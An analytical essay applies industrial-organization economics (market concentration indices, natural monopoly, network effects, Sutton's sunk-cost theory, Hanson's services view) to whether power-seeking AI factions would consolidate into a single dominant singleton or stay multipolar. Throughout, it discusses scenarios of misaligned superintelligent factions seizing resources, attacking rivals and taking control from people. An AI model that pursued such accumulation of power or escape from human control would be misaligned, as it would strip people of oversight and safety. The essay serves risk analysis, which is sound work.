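# Market concentration as an analogy for consolidation among rival AI systems

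## Why rival AI systems are compared with rival firms

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold most of an industry's sales. Economists in the field of industrial organization study how firms compete and why some industries settle on one supplier, some on a handful and some on thousands. Writers on AI risk draw on this work to consider whether, if several AI systems came to hold power in the world, there would still be several in the long run or eventually only one. Firms are a useful comparison because large numbers of them have grown, shrunk, merged and disappeared, and left records of it. But firms compete under a government, and AI systems that powerful might not be subject to one.

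The rivals here are AI factions, each consisting of one or more AI systems that pursue shared aims with their own resources, in rivalry with others. A thousand copies of one model that pool all their resources for a single purpose are one faction, much as a supermarket chain with a thousand shops is one firm. Two copies of the same model with separate resources and opposed purposes are two factions.

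The singleton is at one end of the range of outcomes. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine whose plans no one could stop. A singleton may contain a great variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. It may also arise without conquest, if all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept the same values.

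A multipolar world has several independent powers, none able to overrule the rest. It consolidates when the number of independent rivals falls or the largest holds a growing share of power. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to his later book on machine intelligence, describes the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the most vocal proponent of the opposite view.

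### Why the number of factions matters to people

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people are probably safer with several superintelligent systems than with one. Suppose that every new system that plans strategically and seeks power has a ten percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, there is a ten percent chance that it is aligned. But if a large population of systems survives, the law of large numbers implies that about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people will have advocates among the powerful. The philosophers add that even if most systems are unfriendly, people might keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

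How much this helps depends on how many aligned factions people need. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein speak of a "critical mass" of aligned systems but don't say how large it must be. If one aligned faction in twenty is enough, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If people need three tenths of the factions, or six out of twenty, the chance is about 1 percent, much worse than the 10 percent chance with a single draw. As the number of factions grows, the aligned share is more likely to be close to a tenth, which helps only if a tenth is enough.

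The calculation also treats each system as an independent draw, but systems trained with similar methods might well turn out aligned or misaligned together. In the extreme case, they all turn out the same way, and any number of systems is again equivalent to a single draw at ten percent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein raise another objection to their own view. Several superintelligences might fight long wars that none of them wins, and humanity could become a "civilian casualty" even if many of the combatants were aligned. They concede that if lasting conflict is likely enough, people might do better to gamble once on a single dominant superintelligence, but they still tentatively favour having several.

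A rough inequality, introduced here, shows where the disagreement lies. Let *a* be the chance that a lone winner is aligned, *s* the chance that people keep enough influence among several factions at peace, and *c* the chance of a lasting conflict that people do not survive. Several factions are safer when *s*(1 − *c*) is greater than *a*. If *a* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.5, *c* would have to exceed 80 percent before the lone winner was safer. If *a* stays at 0.1 but *s* is 0.12, a *c* of 20 percent would be enough. Nobody has a good estimate of any of these quantities, so the case for several factions rests more on a judgement about politics among superintelligences than on known probabilities.

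Bostrom's essay gives reasons for and against a singleton. A singleton could end arms races, which are costly even when no war follows, and could solve other coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. The objection is that "All the eggs are in one basket." Today, people can emigrate from a state that adopts a ruinous system, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to societies that do better, but none of these correctives would work inside a bad singleton.

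All of this assumes that several factions survive. If the weaker ones soon fall or join the leader, the outcome for people again depends on whether a single faction is aligned. If one faction in ten is aligned, the last survivor will be aligned about one time in ten, unless alignment helps or hinders a faction in the contest. The case for preferring several factions therefore requires reasons to think that several can last. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein spend most of their paper on that question, using a model of attack and defense.

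### States as firms

The comparison with firms is older than worries about AI. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz defined the structure of world politics through its states, as economists define a market through its firms, and wrote that "states, especially big ones, are like major corporations". Tong (2024), in *State of nature versus states as firms*, points out that readers have usually credited Waltz with a different picture, Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people with no ruler over them are always ready to fight. Tong argues that the firm comparison better explains how Waltz reached his premises, and that it accounts for how competition changes the competitors, which the Hobbesian picture leaves out. Waltz used the comparison mainly to explain how self-interested states constrain one another with no authority over them,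 which does not amount to a forecast of how many will survive.

### Measuring concentration

Economists commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. A firm with the whole market scores 100², or 10,000. Four firms with 25 percent each score 4 × 625, or 2,500. Shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent give 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 100, or 5,200. Nearly all of that total comes from the largest firm, because squaring gives large shares extra weight.

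Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal rivals that would be just as concentrated, because *n* equal rivals always have an HHI of 10,000/*n*. Economists call this the effective number, and it is easier to read than the HHI itself. It is 4 for the four equal rivals and 1.9 for the giant with three small competitors.

| Shares (percent) | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2,500 | 4.0 |
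| 50, 25, 25 | 3,750 | 2.7 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 5,200 | 1.9 |
| 70, 20, 10 | 5,400 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.0 |

The index responds to both kinds of consolidation. It equals 10,000/*n*, where *n* is the number of rivals, plus the sum of the squared gaps between each share and an equal share. For shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the first part is 2,500, which reflects that there are only four rivals, and the second is 2,700, which reflects how unequal their shares are.

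A merger between rivals with shares *a* and *b* raises the HHI by 2*ab*, if nothing else changes. The rise is 1,250 when two of four equal rivals merge, but only 200 when two of the small rivals in the lopsided case merge. In the lopsided case the index can be misleading, because concentration rises even though the leader faces a stronger opponent than before. This could matter a great deal to factions worried about a dominant neighbour.

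American competition authorities use the index to screen mergers. Under the Merger Guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in December 2023, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and either takes place in such a market or creates one. The guidelines remained in force after the change of administration in 2025. Conversable Economist's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines Will Remain* (2025) quotes a memorandum in which Andrew Ferguson, the new chairman of the FTC, told his staff that the guidelines "are in effect". Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still uses them.

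Five equal rivals have an HHI of 2,000. By the American standard, any world with five or fewer factions is therefore highly concentrated, even if they divide power equally. This is not alarming by itself, because a market may stay above the threshold indefinitely without approaching monopoly. The agencies set the threshold to catch mergers that would hurt customers and other trading partners, and they have changed it before. The 2010 guidelines put it at 2,500.

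No value of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) below 10,000 marks the point where a multipolar world becomes a singleton. When one faction holds 70 percent of all resources and the HHI is 5,200, the world is a singleton if that faction can disarm the others at will, but it is still multipolar if each of the others can threaten that faction with unacceptable damage.

### What a share of power would be

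A firm's market share is usually its share of an industry's sales, measured in money. A faction's strength depends on several things that have no common unit: computing power, which limits how many copies of a system can run and how fast; the energy to run them; weapons; and human allies, who can supply labour, territory and legal standing. The invented numbers below show how four factions might divide these.

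| Faction | Computing power | Energy | Weapons | Human allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 25 | 70 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| D | 10 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| HHI | 5,200 | 2,500 | 5,200 | 3,400 |

A dominates computing and B dominates weapons, so averaging each faction's four shares doesn't help predict what happens next. The averaged shares give an HHI of about 2,560, an effective number of 3.9, which is what four nearly equal factions would produce. If B can seize A's data centres intact, the share of weapons is what matters. If A can use its computing power to design better weapons within a month, B's lead may matter little.

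Firms face a milder version of this problem, because a firm can normally sell what it has in surplus and buy the inputs it lacks. Factions could trade as well, but a faction that gave another computing power in exchange for weapons would have to trust it to hand the weapons over and not use them. Measuring a faction's share of power with a single figure therefore requires assuming either that trade among the factions works or that somebody knows which resource decides the outcome.

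### What a market takes for granted

Exchange among firms works because someone enforces property rights and contracts. Industrial economics studies rival firms that operate under this enforcement, a ban on violence and limits on mergers, and its findings about how many firms survive come from those conditions.

Property rights let a small firm keep its factory however large a competitor grows. *Superintelligence 17* lists strong protection of property rights among the assumptions behind Bostrom's forecasts of wages and capital income in a multipolar world. Contracts let firms cooperate without trusting each other. They also let firms combine, because a court will hold the new company to the terms on which the old owners sold. The ban on violence protects weak firms from strong ones, and it also protects the leading firm from smaller rivals that might otherwise band together and destroy its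 plant.

An authority outside the market sets limits on mergers, and these can apply even when a firm is in serious trouble. Fairfield Medical Center, an Ohio hospital that lost more than $37 million on its operations in 2025, agreed to a takeover by a local competitor, OhioHealth. Mondaq reports that the FTC investigated and pressed the hospital to look for other buyers. Fairfield and OhioHealth dropped the deal, and in September 2026 Adena Health, which ran no hospital in the area, announced it would buy Fairfield instead.

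Companies can also get around such limits. *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a survey by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes how large technology companies recruit whole AI research teams and license their work without buying the company, so the deal often falls outside merger notification rules. Microsoft used this approach to hire almost all the staff of Inflection, a smaller AI company. The British competition authority cleared the arrangement under its merger rules, while the European Commission reached no decision for jurisdictional reasons.

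Government limits mergers between firms, runs courts and bans violence, and removing these conditions would affect consolidation in different ways. Without limits on mergers, consolidation should go further than it does among firms, but without courts, mergers would be harder to agree on. Without a ban on violence, the leading faction could attack weaker ones, and weaker factions could join forces against the leader. A finding about markets therefore applies to AI factions only if something else fills government's role or the finding does not depend on that role.

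Writers who make the comparison disagree about whether one AI faction or several would remain. Some expect one, because the largest faction does everything more efficiently and absorbs whatever the others lose. Others expect several, as in many industries, because growth has drawbacks and no leader is best at everything. AI systems could also agree to merge, replacing themselves with one system that pursues a combination of their aims. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI risk, has discussed this possibility by comparing AI systems with corporations. Still others object that force changes the outcome, because a faction that can destroy a competitor doesn't need to outsell it.

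## The case that scale and network effects leave one winner

The argument for a single survivor starts with costs. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one organization can do all its work more cheaply than several can. That organization can undercut its rivals until they leave, and newcomers will struggle to match its prices. Water supply is a standard example, because a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes under the same streets. Those who expect one AI faction to remain think AI could make most of the economy resemble water supply in this respect.

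### When one firm is cheapest

The economist Eli Noam quotes William Baumol's 1977 definition of a natural monopoly as an industry in which production by several firms costs more than production by one. This condition is called subadditive cost. If C(*q*) is the cost of making *q* units, cost is subadditive at a total output *Q* when C(*Q*) is less than C(*q*₁) + C(*q*₂) + … for every way of dividing *Q* among two or more firms.

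Noam adds that natural monopoly and economies of scale are closely related but not identical. In the simplest case, a firm has economies of scale when its average cost per unit falls as it makes more. If average cost falls all the way up to an output of *Q*, cost must be subadditive at *Q*, because every smaller firm would pay more per unit than one firm making everything. But one firm can still be the cheapest arrangement after average cost starts to rise.

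For example, suppose that making *q* units costs a firm 100 + *q* + 0.02*q*². The 100 is a fixed cost, which the firm pays before it makes anything. The *q* is the cost of materials and labour, at one per unit. The last term is the cost of coordinating a large organization, and it grows faster than output.

| Total output | One firm | Two equal firms | One firm, no coordination cost | Two equal firms, no coordination cost |
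|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 275 | 150 | 250 |
| 90 | 352 | 371 | 190 | 290 |
| 100 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| 200 | 1,100 | 800 | 300 | 400 |

Average cost is lowest at an output of about 71 and rises after that. One firm is still cheaper than two until total output reaches 100, because a second firm would have to pay the fixed cost again. At 100, the total cost is 400 with either one firm or two. At 200, it is 1,100 with one firm, 800 with two and 767 with three. Without the coordination term, one firm is cheaper than two by exactly 100 at every output.

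Coordination costs also determine whether a lead grows. Suppose that total output is 200 and one firm makes 150 of it, while a competitor makes the rest. Without coordination costs, the large firm spends 1.67 per unit and the small one spends 3. The large firm can charge 2.50 and make a profit, while the small one would lose money at that price. The large firm can therefore take customers from the small one, and its advantage increases with each customer it takes. With coordination costs, the large firm spends 4.67 per unit and the small one spends 4, so the small firm can cut its price and grow.

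A natural monopoly may have only a slight cost advantage. In the version without coordination costs, one firm saves 100, which is a quarter of what two firms would spend at an output of 200 but only about 1 percent at 10,000. A competitor with slightly better technology could offset a saving that small.

### Removing the cost of coordination

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) argues that AI would remove the last term. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Dai begins with why companies grow and why they stop. Many industries have large economies of scale, which he attributes to things like fixed costs, network effects and the savings when monopolies in different industries merge.

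The savings from mergers are the least obvious of these. Suppose one monopolist makes engines at no cost, another turns them into cars at no further cost, and buyers take 10 − *p* cars at a price of *p*. If each firm sets its price to maximize its own profit, the engine maker charges 5, the car maker charges 7.50, and they sell 2.5 cars for a joint profit of 18.75. A merged firm would supply itself with engines at cost, charge 5 for a car, sell 5 cars and earn 25, so it would make more money and its customers would pay less.

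Gains like these favour ever larger companies. But Dai writes that coordination costs grow faster than the number of people involved, so companies tend to stop growing at a certain size. He then imagines a company whose workers are all AGIs that do what the chief executive intends. Almost all the internal costs caused by differences in values would disappear. The company would not need to monitor its staff, and workers would have no reason to keep information from each other or try to impress their superiors. Economists call many of these losses agency costs, because they arise when those who act for an organization have aims of their own. Without them, companies could grow much bigger, and Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI should not control everything.

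In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had already given a related reason why a multipolar world might later become a singleton. He discusses superorganisms, groups of digital minds that work for a common goal much as ants work for a colony. Such a group would avoid many of the conflicts that make large human organizations inefficient, so it could operate on a larger scale. Dai's version requires only that all the copies serve the same person, even if they have no explicit goals of their own.

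The argument depends on how much of the coordination cost disappears, and Dai claims only that AI would eliminate almost all of the part that comes from differing values. In the example above, one firm is cheaper than two up to a total output of √(200/*k*), where *k* is the number that multiplies *q*². This limit is 100 when *k* is 0.02. If AI cut coordination costs by 99 percent, *k* would fall to 0.0002 and the limit would rise only tenfold, to 1,000. An industry with a total output of 5,000 would still have room for several firms. A hundredfold rise in fixed costs would also multiply the limit by ten, so the argument for a single winner is strongest if coordination gets cheaper while fixed costs rise. Economists also dispute how much of the limit on the size of real firms comes from conflicting aims and how much from difficulties that shared aims would not remove.

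For a single faction to be cheapest overall, cost has to be subadditive across products as well as within each industry, so that making chips and electricity together costs less than making them separately. If cost were subadditive only within each industry, one faction might supply all the electricity and another make all the chips, each dependent on the other, with no single AGI controlling everything. The merger of the engine maker and the car maker is one source of savings across products. Another is that a single AI system may be able to do the work of many industries once someone has paid to build it.

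Dai extends the argument to countries. He thinks it quite plausible that some governments will foresee the advantage, nationalize all their productive resources and put them under one AGI. That AGI might answer to a supreme leader or a small, tightly coordinated group. Such a country could outcompete any that refused to do the same and lacked a compensating advantage.

This last step requires more assumptions than the others, because a firm that can't match its competitors' prices goes bankrupt, but a less productive country can survive for a long time with its own territory and army. To prevail, the more productive country has to turn its advantage into faster growth or greater force. Growth alone could take a long time to matter. If two economies start out equal and grow at 6 and 4 percent a year, the faster one takes about 36 years to reach two thirds of their joint output. And if several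 countries adopt the system, each becomes one very large faction. They would still duplicate each other's fixed costs, so they could gain by combining, but the cost argument doesn't explain why any of them would give up its independence.

### Computing power yields more than it costs

The research organization Epoch AI gives another reason to think that size helps AI systems. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. It can use additional chips to run more copies or to train a better model, which makes every copy more productive. Human workers benefit from innovation too, but nobody can train one worker and then make a million copies.

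Let *T* be the computing power used to train a model and *I* the computing power used to run it. Epoch AI assumes that doubling *I* doubles output, because twice as many copies of a model do twice as much work. It also assumes that developers can trade one kind of computing power for the other. If a model is trained with ten times as much computing power, it needs only 1/10*ᶜ* as much to run and produce the same output, where *c* is a positive number. Together, these assumptions imply that output is proportional to *I* × *Tᶜ*. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If *c* is 1, doubling both *T* and *I* quadruples output.

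Epoch AI applies this formula to a whole economy, but it also has consequences for rivals. Suppose *c* is 1 and two factions each have half the world's chips and train their own models. Each produces a quarter of what one faction with all the chips would produce, so together they produce half as much as they would if they combined. If one faction has 60 percent of the chips and the other has 40, the larger one produces 2.25 times as much as the smaller, or 69 percent of the total.

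The advantage could also grow over time. Epoch AI describes a simplified economy in which AI systems make computer chips and all output goes into making more chips. Each time the stock of chips doubles, so does the training behind the models, and the growth rate is multiplied by 2*ᶜ*, so growth accelerates. If two factions each ran such an economy, the one with more chips and better-trained models would grow at a higher percentage rate, and its share would rise even if it never attacked the other.

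Epoch AI acknowledges that the argument ignores the fall in prices as output grows. It also notes that developers can usually trade training compute for inference compute only over a few orders of magnitude, and that for any given task, more training probably stops bringing meaningful improvement at some point. Increasing returns would then stop after a certain number of doublings. Two factions that had both passed that point would lose little by remaining separate, at least on that task. The loss from division also depends on each faction training its own model. A small faction that bought, copied or stole the leader's model would benefit from the leader's training without having to repeat it.

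### Network effects and tipping

Size can also make a product more attractive through network effects, in which a product or group becomes more valuable to each member as more join. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish several sources of these effects. A telephone is more useful when there are more people to call. A popular computer attracts more software. A common make of car is easier to get repaired, and a shortage of repair shops initially held back sales of foreign cars in the United States.

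In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms sell products that differ only in the size of their networks. Customers first form expectations about each network's size, and the firms then decide how much to sell. Katz and Shapiro keep only the outcomes in which those expectations prove correct. There can be more than one such outcome, including some in which several firms share the market and others in which only one firm sells anything. If customers expect a firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate.

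A single firm can take the whole market when the network is worth enough compared with the product itself. Let *A* be the most that anyone would pay, above the cost of production, for a product with no other users, and let *v*(*y*) be the value that a network of *y* users adds. If each price cut of one unit brings in one more customer, the condition is that *v*(*A*) is at least *A*. The leading firm then serves at least *A* customers, and a competitor that nobody expects to succeed can't sell at a profit. However, the model always has another outcome in which all the firms sell equal amounts, no matter how many there are, so network effects alone don't determine whether one firm wins. Fixed costs, by contrast, limit the number of firms that a market can support.

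Whether a single winner emerges can depend on how people react to an early lead. Suppose two networks charge the same price and everyone joins exactly one. Each member gains *b* times their network's share of all members. Tastes are spread evenly from people who would give up *t* to be in the first network to people who would give up *t* to be in the second. If everyone repeatedly looks at the current shares and chooses again, the leader's margin over 50 percent is multiplied by *b*/*t* each time.

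| Round | Leader's share if *b* is twice *t* | Leader's share if *b* is half of *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 70% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 90% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 50.3% |

When *b* is greater than *t*, a share of 55 percent grows to 100 percent. Economists call it tipping when a small lead grows by itself until one competitor has nearly the whole market. When *t* is greater than *b*, the lead disappears and the market returns to an even split.

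The smaller network could stop the slide by charging less. If the leader's share is *s*, the discount has to be (*b* − *t*)(2*s* − 1). With *b* at 2 and *t* at 1, that is 0.1 when the leader has 55 percent of the market and 0.8 when it has 90 percent. The required discount is much smaller early on, which gives competitors in such markets a reason to accept heavy losses at the start.

The early lead may be due to chance. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a working paper by the economist Brian Arthur, models two competing technologies that each get better as more people adopt them. Half of the adopters prefer the first technology and half prefer the second, and they arrive one at a time in random order. Suppose that an adopter's preference is worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value. At first, everyone follows their own preference, so the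 lead moves back and forth at random. But once one technology is ahead by 11, everyone chooses it from then on, even those who prefer the other one. With these numbers, one technology reaches that lead after an average of 121 adopters.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) concludes that an economy can become locked in to a technology that is not necessarily efficient. Knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict which technology will win, and standard taxes or subsidies can't easily change the result. If AI factions compete under similar conditions, the winner may not be the most capable or the best for people.

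Arthur's working paper also describes exceptions. Both technologies can survive if the benefits of further adoption run out. Two types of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s, because one was more efficient but worked with only a narrow range of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades. In the two-network example, this corresponds to a large *t*. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object more generally that economists have often mistaken network effects for market failures, when ownership and contracts can deal with many of them. Their argument disputes that the outcome is wasteful but leaves open whether markets tip. It would also be weaker for AI factions if nobody could enforce their property rights and contracts.

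Tipping may be relevant to another of Dai's ideas, coordination sold as a service. A provider's AI system might, for example, arrange agreements among its clients and check that they keep them. A client would gain more if more of its potential partners used the same provider, and this gain corresponds to *b*. Clients would also differ in which provider they trusted or found suitable, which corresponds to *t*. An organization might refuse to use a provider that worked closely with its enemies, however many others had signed up. If the gain from more partners outweighed such differences, and each client used only one provider, the largest provider would end up with every client.

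Compatibility could prevent this. If clients of different providers could make agreements as easily as clients of the same one, everyone would in effect belong to a single network, and a small provider would be at no disadvantage. But Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society as a whole, while firms with small networks tend to want it. A small firm can sometimes achieve compatibility alone by building an adapter, as Honeywell did in the 1960s with a program that let its computers run software written for IBM's. A leading provider of coordination would therefore have a motive to shut out its competitors' clients, which the competitors would have reason to get around by building adapters of their own.

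Even a complete monopoly in this service would not necessarily be a singleton, because independent factions could all use one provider, much as rival businesses can all use one telephone company. The provider would become a singleton only if it could overrule its clients, perhaps because they had given it control of weapons or computers to enforce their agreements.

### Companies that build AI

Some of these forces already affect the companies that develop AI. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Training such a model has a large fixed cost, adapting it to a particular use adds a smaller one, and running it is relatively cheap. The paper cites estimates that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that spending on computing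 for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year. Because one model can edit text, check code and give health advice, the savings from size also extend across industries.

As fixed costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer companies. Korinek and Vipra call this "a growing force towards natural monopoly". They also expect the market to grow as models become more capable, which would make room for more companies. They think it is unclear whether required investment or expected profits will rise faster.

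Korinek and Vipra compare the AI industry with digital platforms such as social networks, where many companies entered and lost money for years before one or a few became dominant. Network effects are much weaker for foundation models, because someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when others join. Users generate data that developers can train on, but this is not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that learning from data can favour companies that are behind if additional data loses its value quickly enough. Habit probably protects the leader more, since many people don't bother to switch.

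Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" that they find only among foundation models. A company with better models for its own use can develop the next version faster, because the models help with programming and other research. The leader may keep extending its lead as long as further progress does not become difficult too quickly. If a model could eventually improve itself without human help, they expect the process to speed up and create a large monopoly.

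In November 2024, the industry was not close to having a single winner. An earlier draft of the paper, from September 2023, had described OpenAI's GPT-4 as having a significant technological lead. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking. One of them, xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI still had a clear lead in users and revenue, but its technical lead had shrunk while training costs were rising fast.

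Korinek and Vipra's analysis concerns companies, which sell AI systems as products, raise money from investors and answer to governments. The danger Korinek and Vipra describe with AGI is that whoever controls it would accumulate great power. Autonomous AI factions would face only some of the same forces. User habit would protect a leading faction only if it depended on human customers. High training costs would matter to any faction that built its own models. The intelligence feedback loop could matter most because it requires no customers, but the leader would have to keep its models and research from its rivals.

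## The case that several rivals survive

Most industries never consolidate into one firm, including some that seem likely to. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib give the examples of airlines and power plants, which have high fixed costs and low running costs but still support competition. If AI is more like airlines than water supply, power could stay divided among several factions. Goldstein has also argued, with Kirk-Giannini, that people are safer with several superintelligences.

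### Why most industries keep several firms

One reason several rivals can survive is that their products differ. Suppose a firm makes a standard product, and a competitor would have to pay a fixed cost of 100 to make a different version. If 40 customers will each pay 3 more than it costs to serve them, the competitor earns 120 above its running costs, which covers the fixed cost, and it survives. The first firm would also have to pay 100 to make the second version, so its size gives it little advantage.

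Customers may also multi-home, or use several suppliers at once. The earlier example of tipping, in which a share of 55 percent grew to 100 percent, assumed that everyone joined exactly one network. If joining a second network takes little money or effort, members of the smaller network can reach everyone without leaving it, and the larger network loses much of its advantage. Facebook has a massive user base, but TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube coexist with it.

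Even a very large lead can disappear. MySpace collapsed soon after Facebook entered its market. American railways had a large cost advantage in the late 1800s and lost much of it once trucks arrived in the 1920s. Newcomers like these offer something better or different, while imitators copy what already works and avoid the cost of discovering it.

Several firms can last only if something limits price competition. If two firms sell identical products and compete only on price, each undercuts the other until the price just covers running costs, and neither recovers what it spent to enter. The economist Ian Sheldon explains in *The Biotechnology Sector* (2008) that such a market has room for only one firm, however large the market is. Fierce price competition therefore makes the weaker rivals less likely to last unless their products differ.

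### Sutton's floor under concentration

The number of survivors also depends on how firms compete. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), John Sutton combined game theory with studies of twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Sunk costs are costs that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market, such as spending on research or advertising. Sutton distinguished between markets where technology determines these costs and markets where firms choose to raise them to offer something better.

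Suppose that customers spend a total of *S*, that *N* identical firms each choose how much to produce, and that each firm has a sunk cost of *F*. In the model that Sheldon sets out, each firm earns *S*/*N*² before it pays the sunk cost. Firms keep entering until these earnings equal *F*, so *N* is √(*S*/*F*). If *F* stays at 1, total spending of 16 supports four firms and total spending of 1,600 supports forty.

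Now suppose firms can improve quality by spending more. An improvement that wins one percent of the market costs the same whatever the market's size, but it is worth a hundred times more when the market is a hundred times larger. Every firm therefore spends more as the market grows. A newcomer has to match the higher quality, so growth in sales no longer makes room for more firms.

Let *γ* be the percentage by which sunk costs rise when a firm raises quality by one percent. In a large market, the number of firms, *N*, settles where *N* + 1/*N* − 2 = *γ*/2. If *γ* is 4.5, the market settles at four firms.

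| Market size | Firms if sunk cost stays at 1 | Firms if they compete on quality | Sunk cost per firm with quality competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 64 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 4 | 100 |
| 160,000 | 400 | 4 | 10,000 |

When quality is cheaper to improve (a lower *γ*), spending escalates further and fewer firms remain. The formula gives five firms when *γ* is 6.4, about three when it is 2.7, and two even when it is close to 1.

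However, Sutton's general result sets only a minimum level of concentration. The four equal firms in the table have an HHI of 2,500, and other assumptions could give a much higher figure. Sheldon describes a later version of the theory in which a monopolist can keep everyone else out by setting quality high enough, as long as customers regard the products as at least partial substitutes. The theory therefore explains why a growing market may not fill up with small firms, but we need evidence from actual industries to show that such a market ends up with a few firms instead of one.

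Supermarkets are the best-documented case. Ellickson, in *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?*, divided nearly the whole United States into 51 markets. Four to six firms made most of the sales in each market, regardless of its size. Larger markets had more firms in total, but the additional ones ran low-quality stores. Román (2010), in *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry*, found that supermarket concentration in Chile also did not vary with market size. In kinds of retail where firms had less reason to compete through advertising, concentration was lower in larger markets. A Brazilian study that Román cites did not find this pattern.

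Sunk costs can also keep weak firms in business. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* compares 31 chemical products and finds that, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry, products with a higher ratio of sunk to variable costs had more producers. A likely reason is that a company that has already paid for a plant gains little by closing it while sales still cover the running costs. An AI faction that had built its data centres and trained its models would be in a similar position.

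Sutton's later work explains when many firms can survive in a market with heavy spending. If research on one type of product doesn't help with another, and customers don't regard the two as substitutes, a firm that outspends everyone on the first type wins few customers from makers of the second. Each type can then have its own leader. General-purpose AI models seem closer to the opposite case, because the same training improves them at many tasks. Sutton's account therefore suggests a market with a few large rivals, unless AI splits into separate specialities.

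### Hanson's economy of services

The economist Robin Hanson expects the AI market to split among rival firms. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he recalls that Marx and Engels expected each industry to end up under one main monopolist, and these monopolists to merge into a few giant firms. He writes that most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would become huge. A firm does better to make something itself than to buy it when the thing needs tight coordination with the firm's main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, Hanson argues, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

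He applies this to a proposal by Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology and AI. Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many services, often supplied by separate firms, with narrow tasks such as interpreting a request, suggesting how to carry it out, or testing a new system. Learning a new task would be a separate service from performing it. The world as a whole could then have superintelligent abilities even though no single system had all of them.

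Hanson had already argued that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that one project rarely makes an advance large enough to overtake everybody else. Drexler's argument is about lumpy tasks, meaning tasks that one system can do alone much more efficiently than several systems that each do a part.

Hanson quotes three critics who think the lumps could be large. Rohin Shah agrees that collections of services will come first, but expects a single general agent to do better at most tasks once someone can build one. He reasons that deep learning has tended to work better when a system learns a whole task than when designers divide it into parts. Peter McCluskey considers a search for a cancer cure. People would have to check every subtask, which might delay the cure by hours or months compared with a unified agent. He has no realistic example in which he expects such a delay to create a strong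 incentive to use a unified agent, but he finds this one "close enough to be unsettling". The third critic points out that many services may need the same underlying abilities, and that combining them would then be more efficient.

Hanson replies that even the best machine learning systems have a lot of internal structure and that systems with a much wider scope will need more. Events since 2019 have favoured his critics on this point. Drexler's examples of separate services included translation, image recognition and speech recognition, and general-purpose models can now do all three. But several companies each sell such a model, so one system may do many tasks without one owner controlling all such systems.

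Hanson's timing also now looks wrong. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put AI at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. His argument for many firms could still hold if progress is fast, provided that it comes in steps small enough for others to match. A more serious problem with applying the argument to AI factions is that buying from outsiders requires contracts. Without courts to enforce them, a faction that can't rely on its suppliers has to make more for itself, so factions might be fewer and more self-sufficient than firms, though there could still be more than one.

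### The argument that AI is not a natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib make the most detailed case that the market for general-purpose models will stay competitive. They mainly reply to the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who think high training costs and the data from a large user base give AI some features of a natural monopoly.

Goldstein and Salib respond that a fixed cost matters only relative to demand. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train, and some have guessed that GPT-5 cost $1 billion. But serving ChatGPT's users may cost around $5 billion, and OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025. In a market that large, a $1 billion upfront cost would not keep competitors out.

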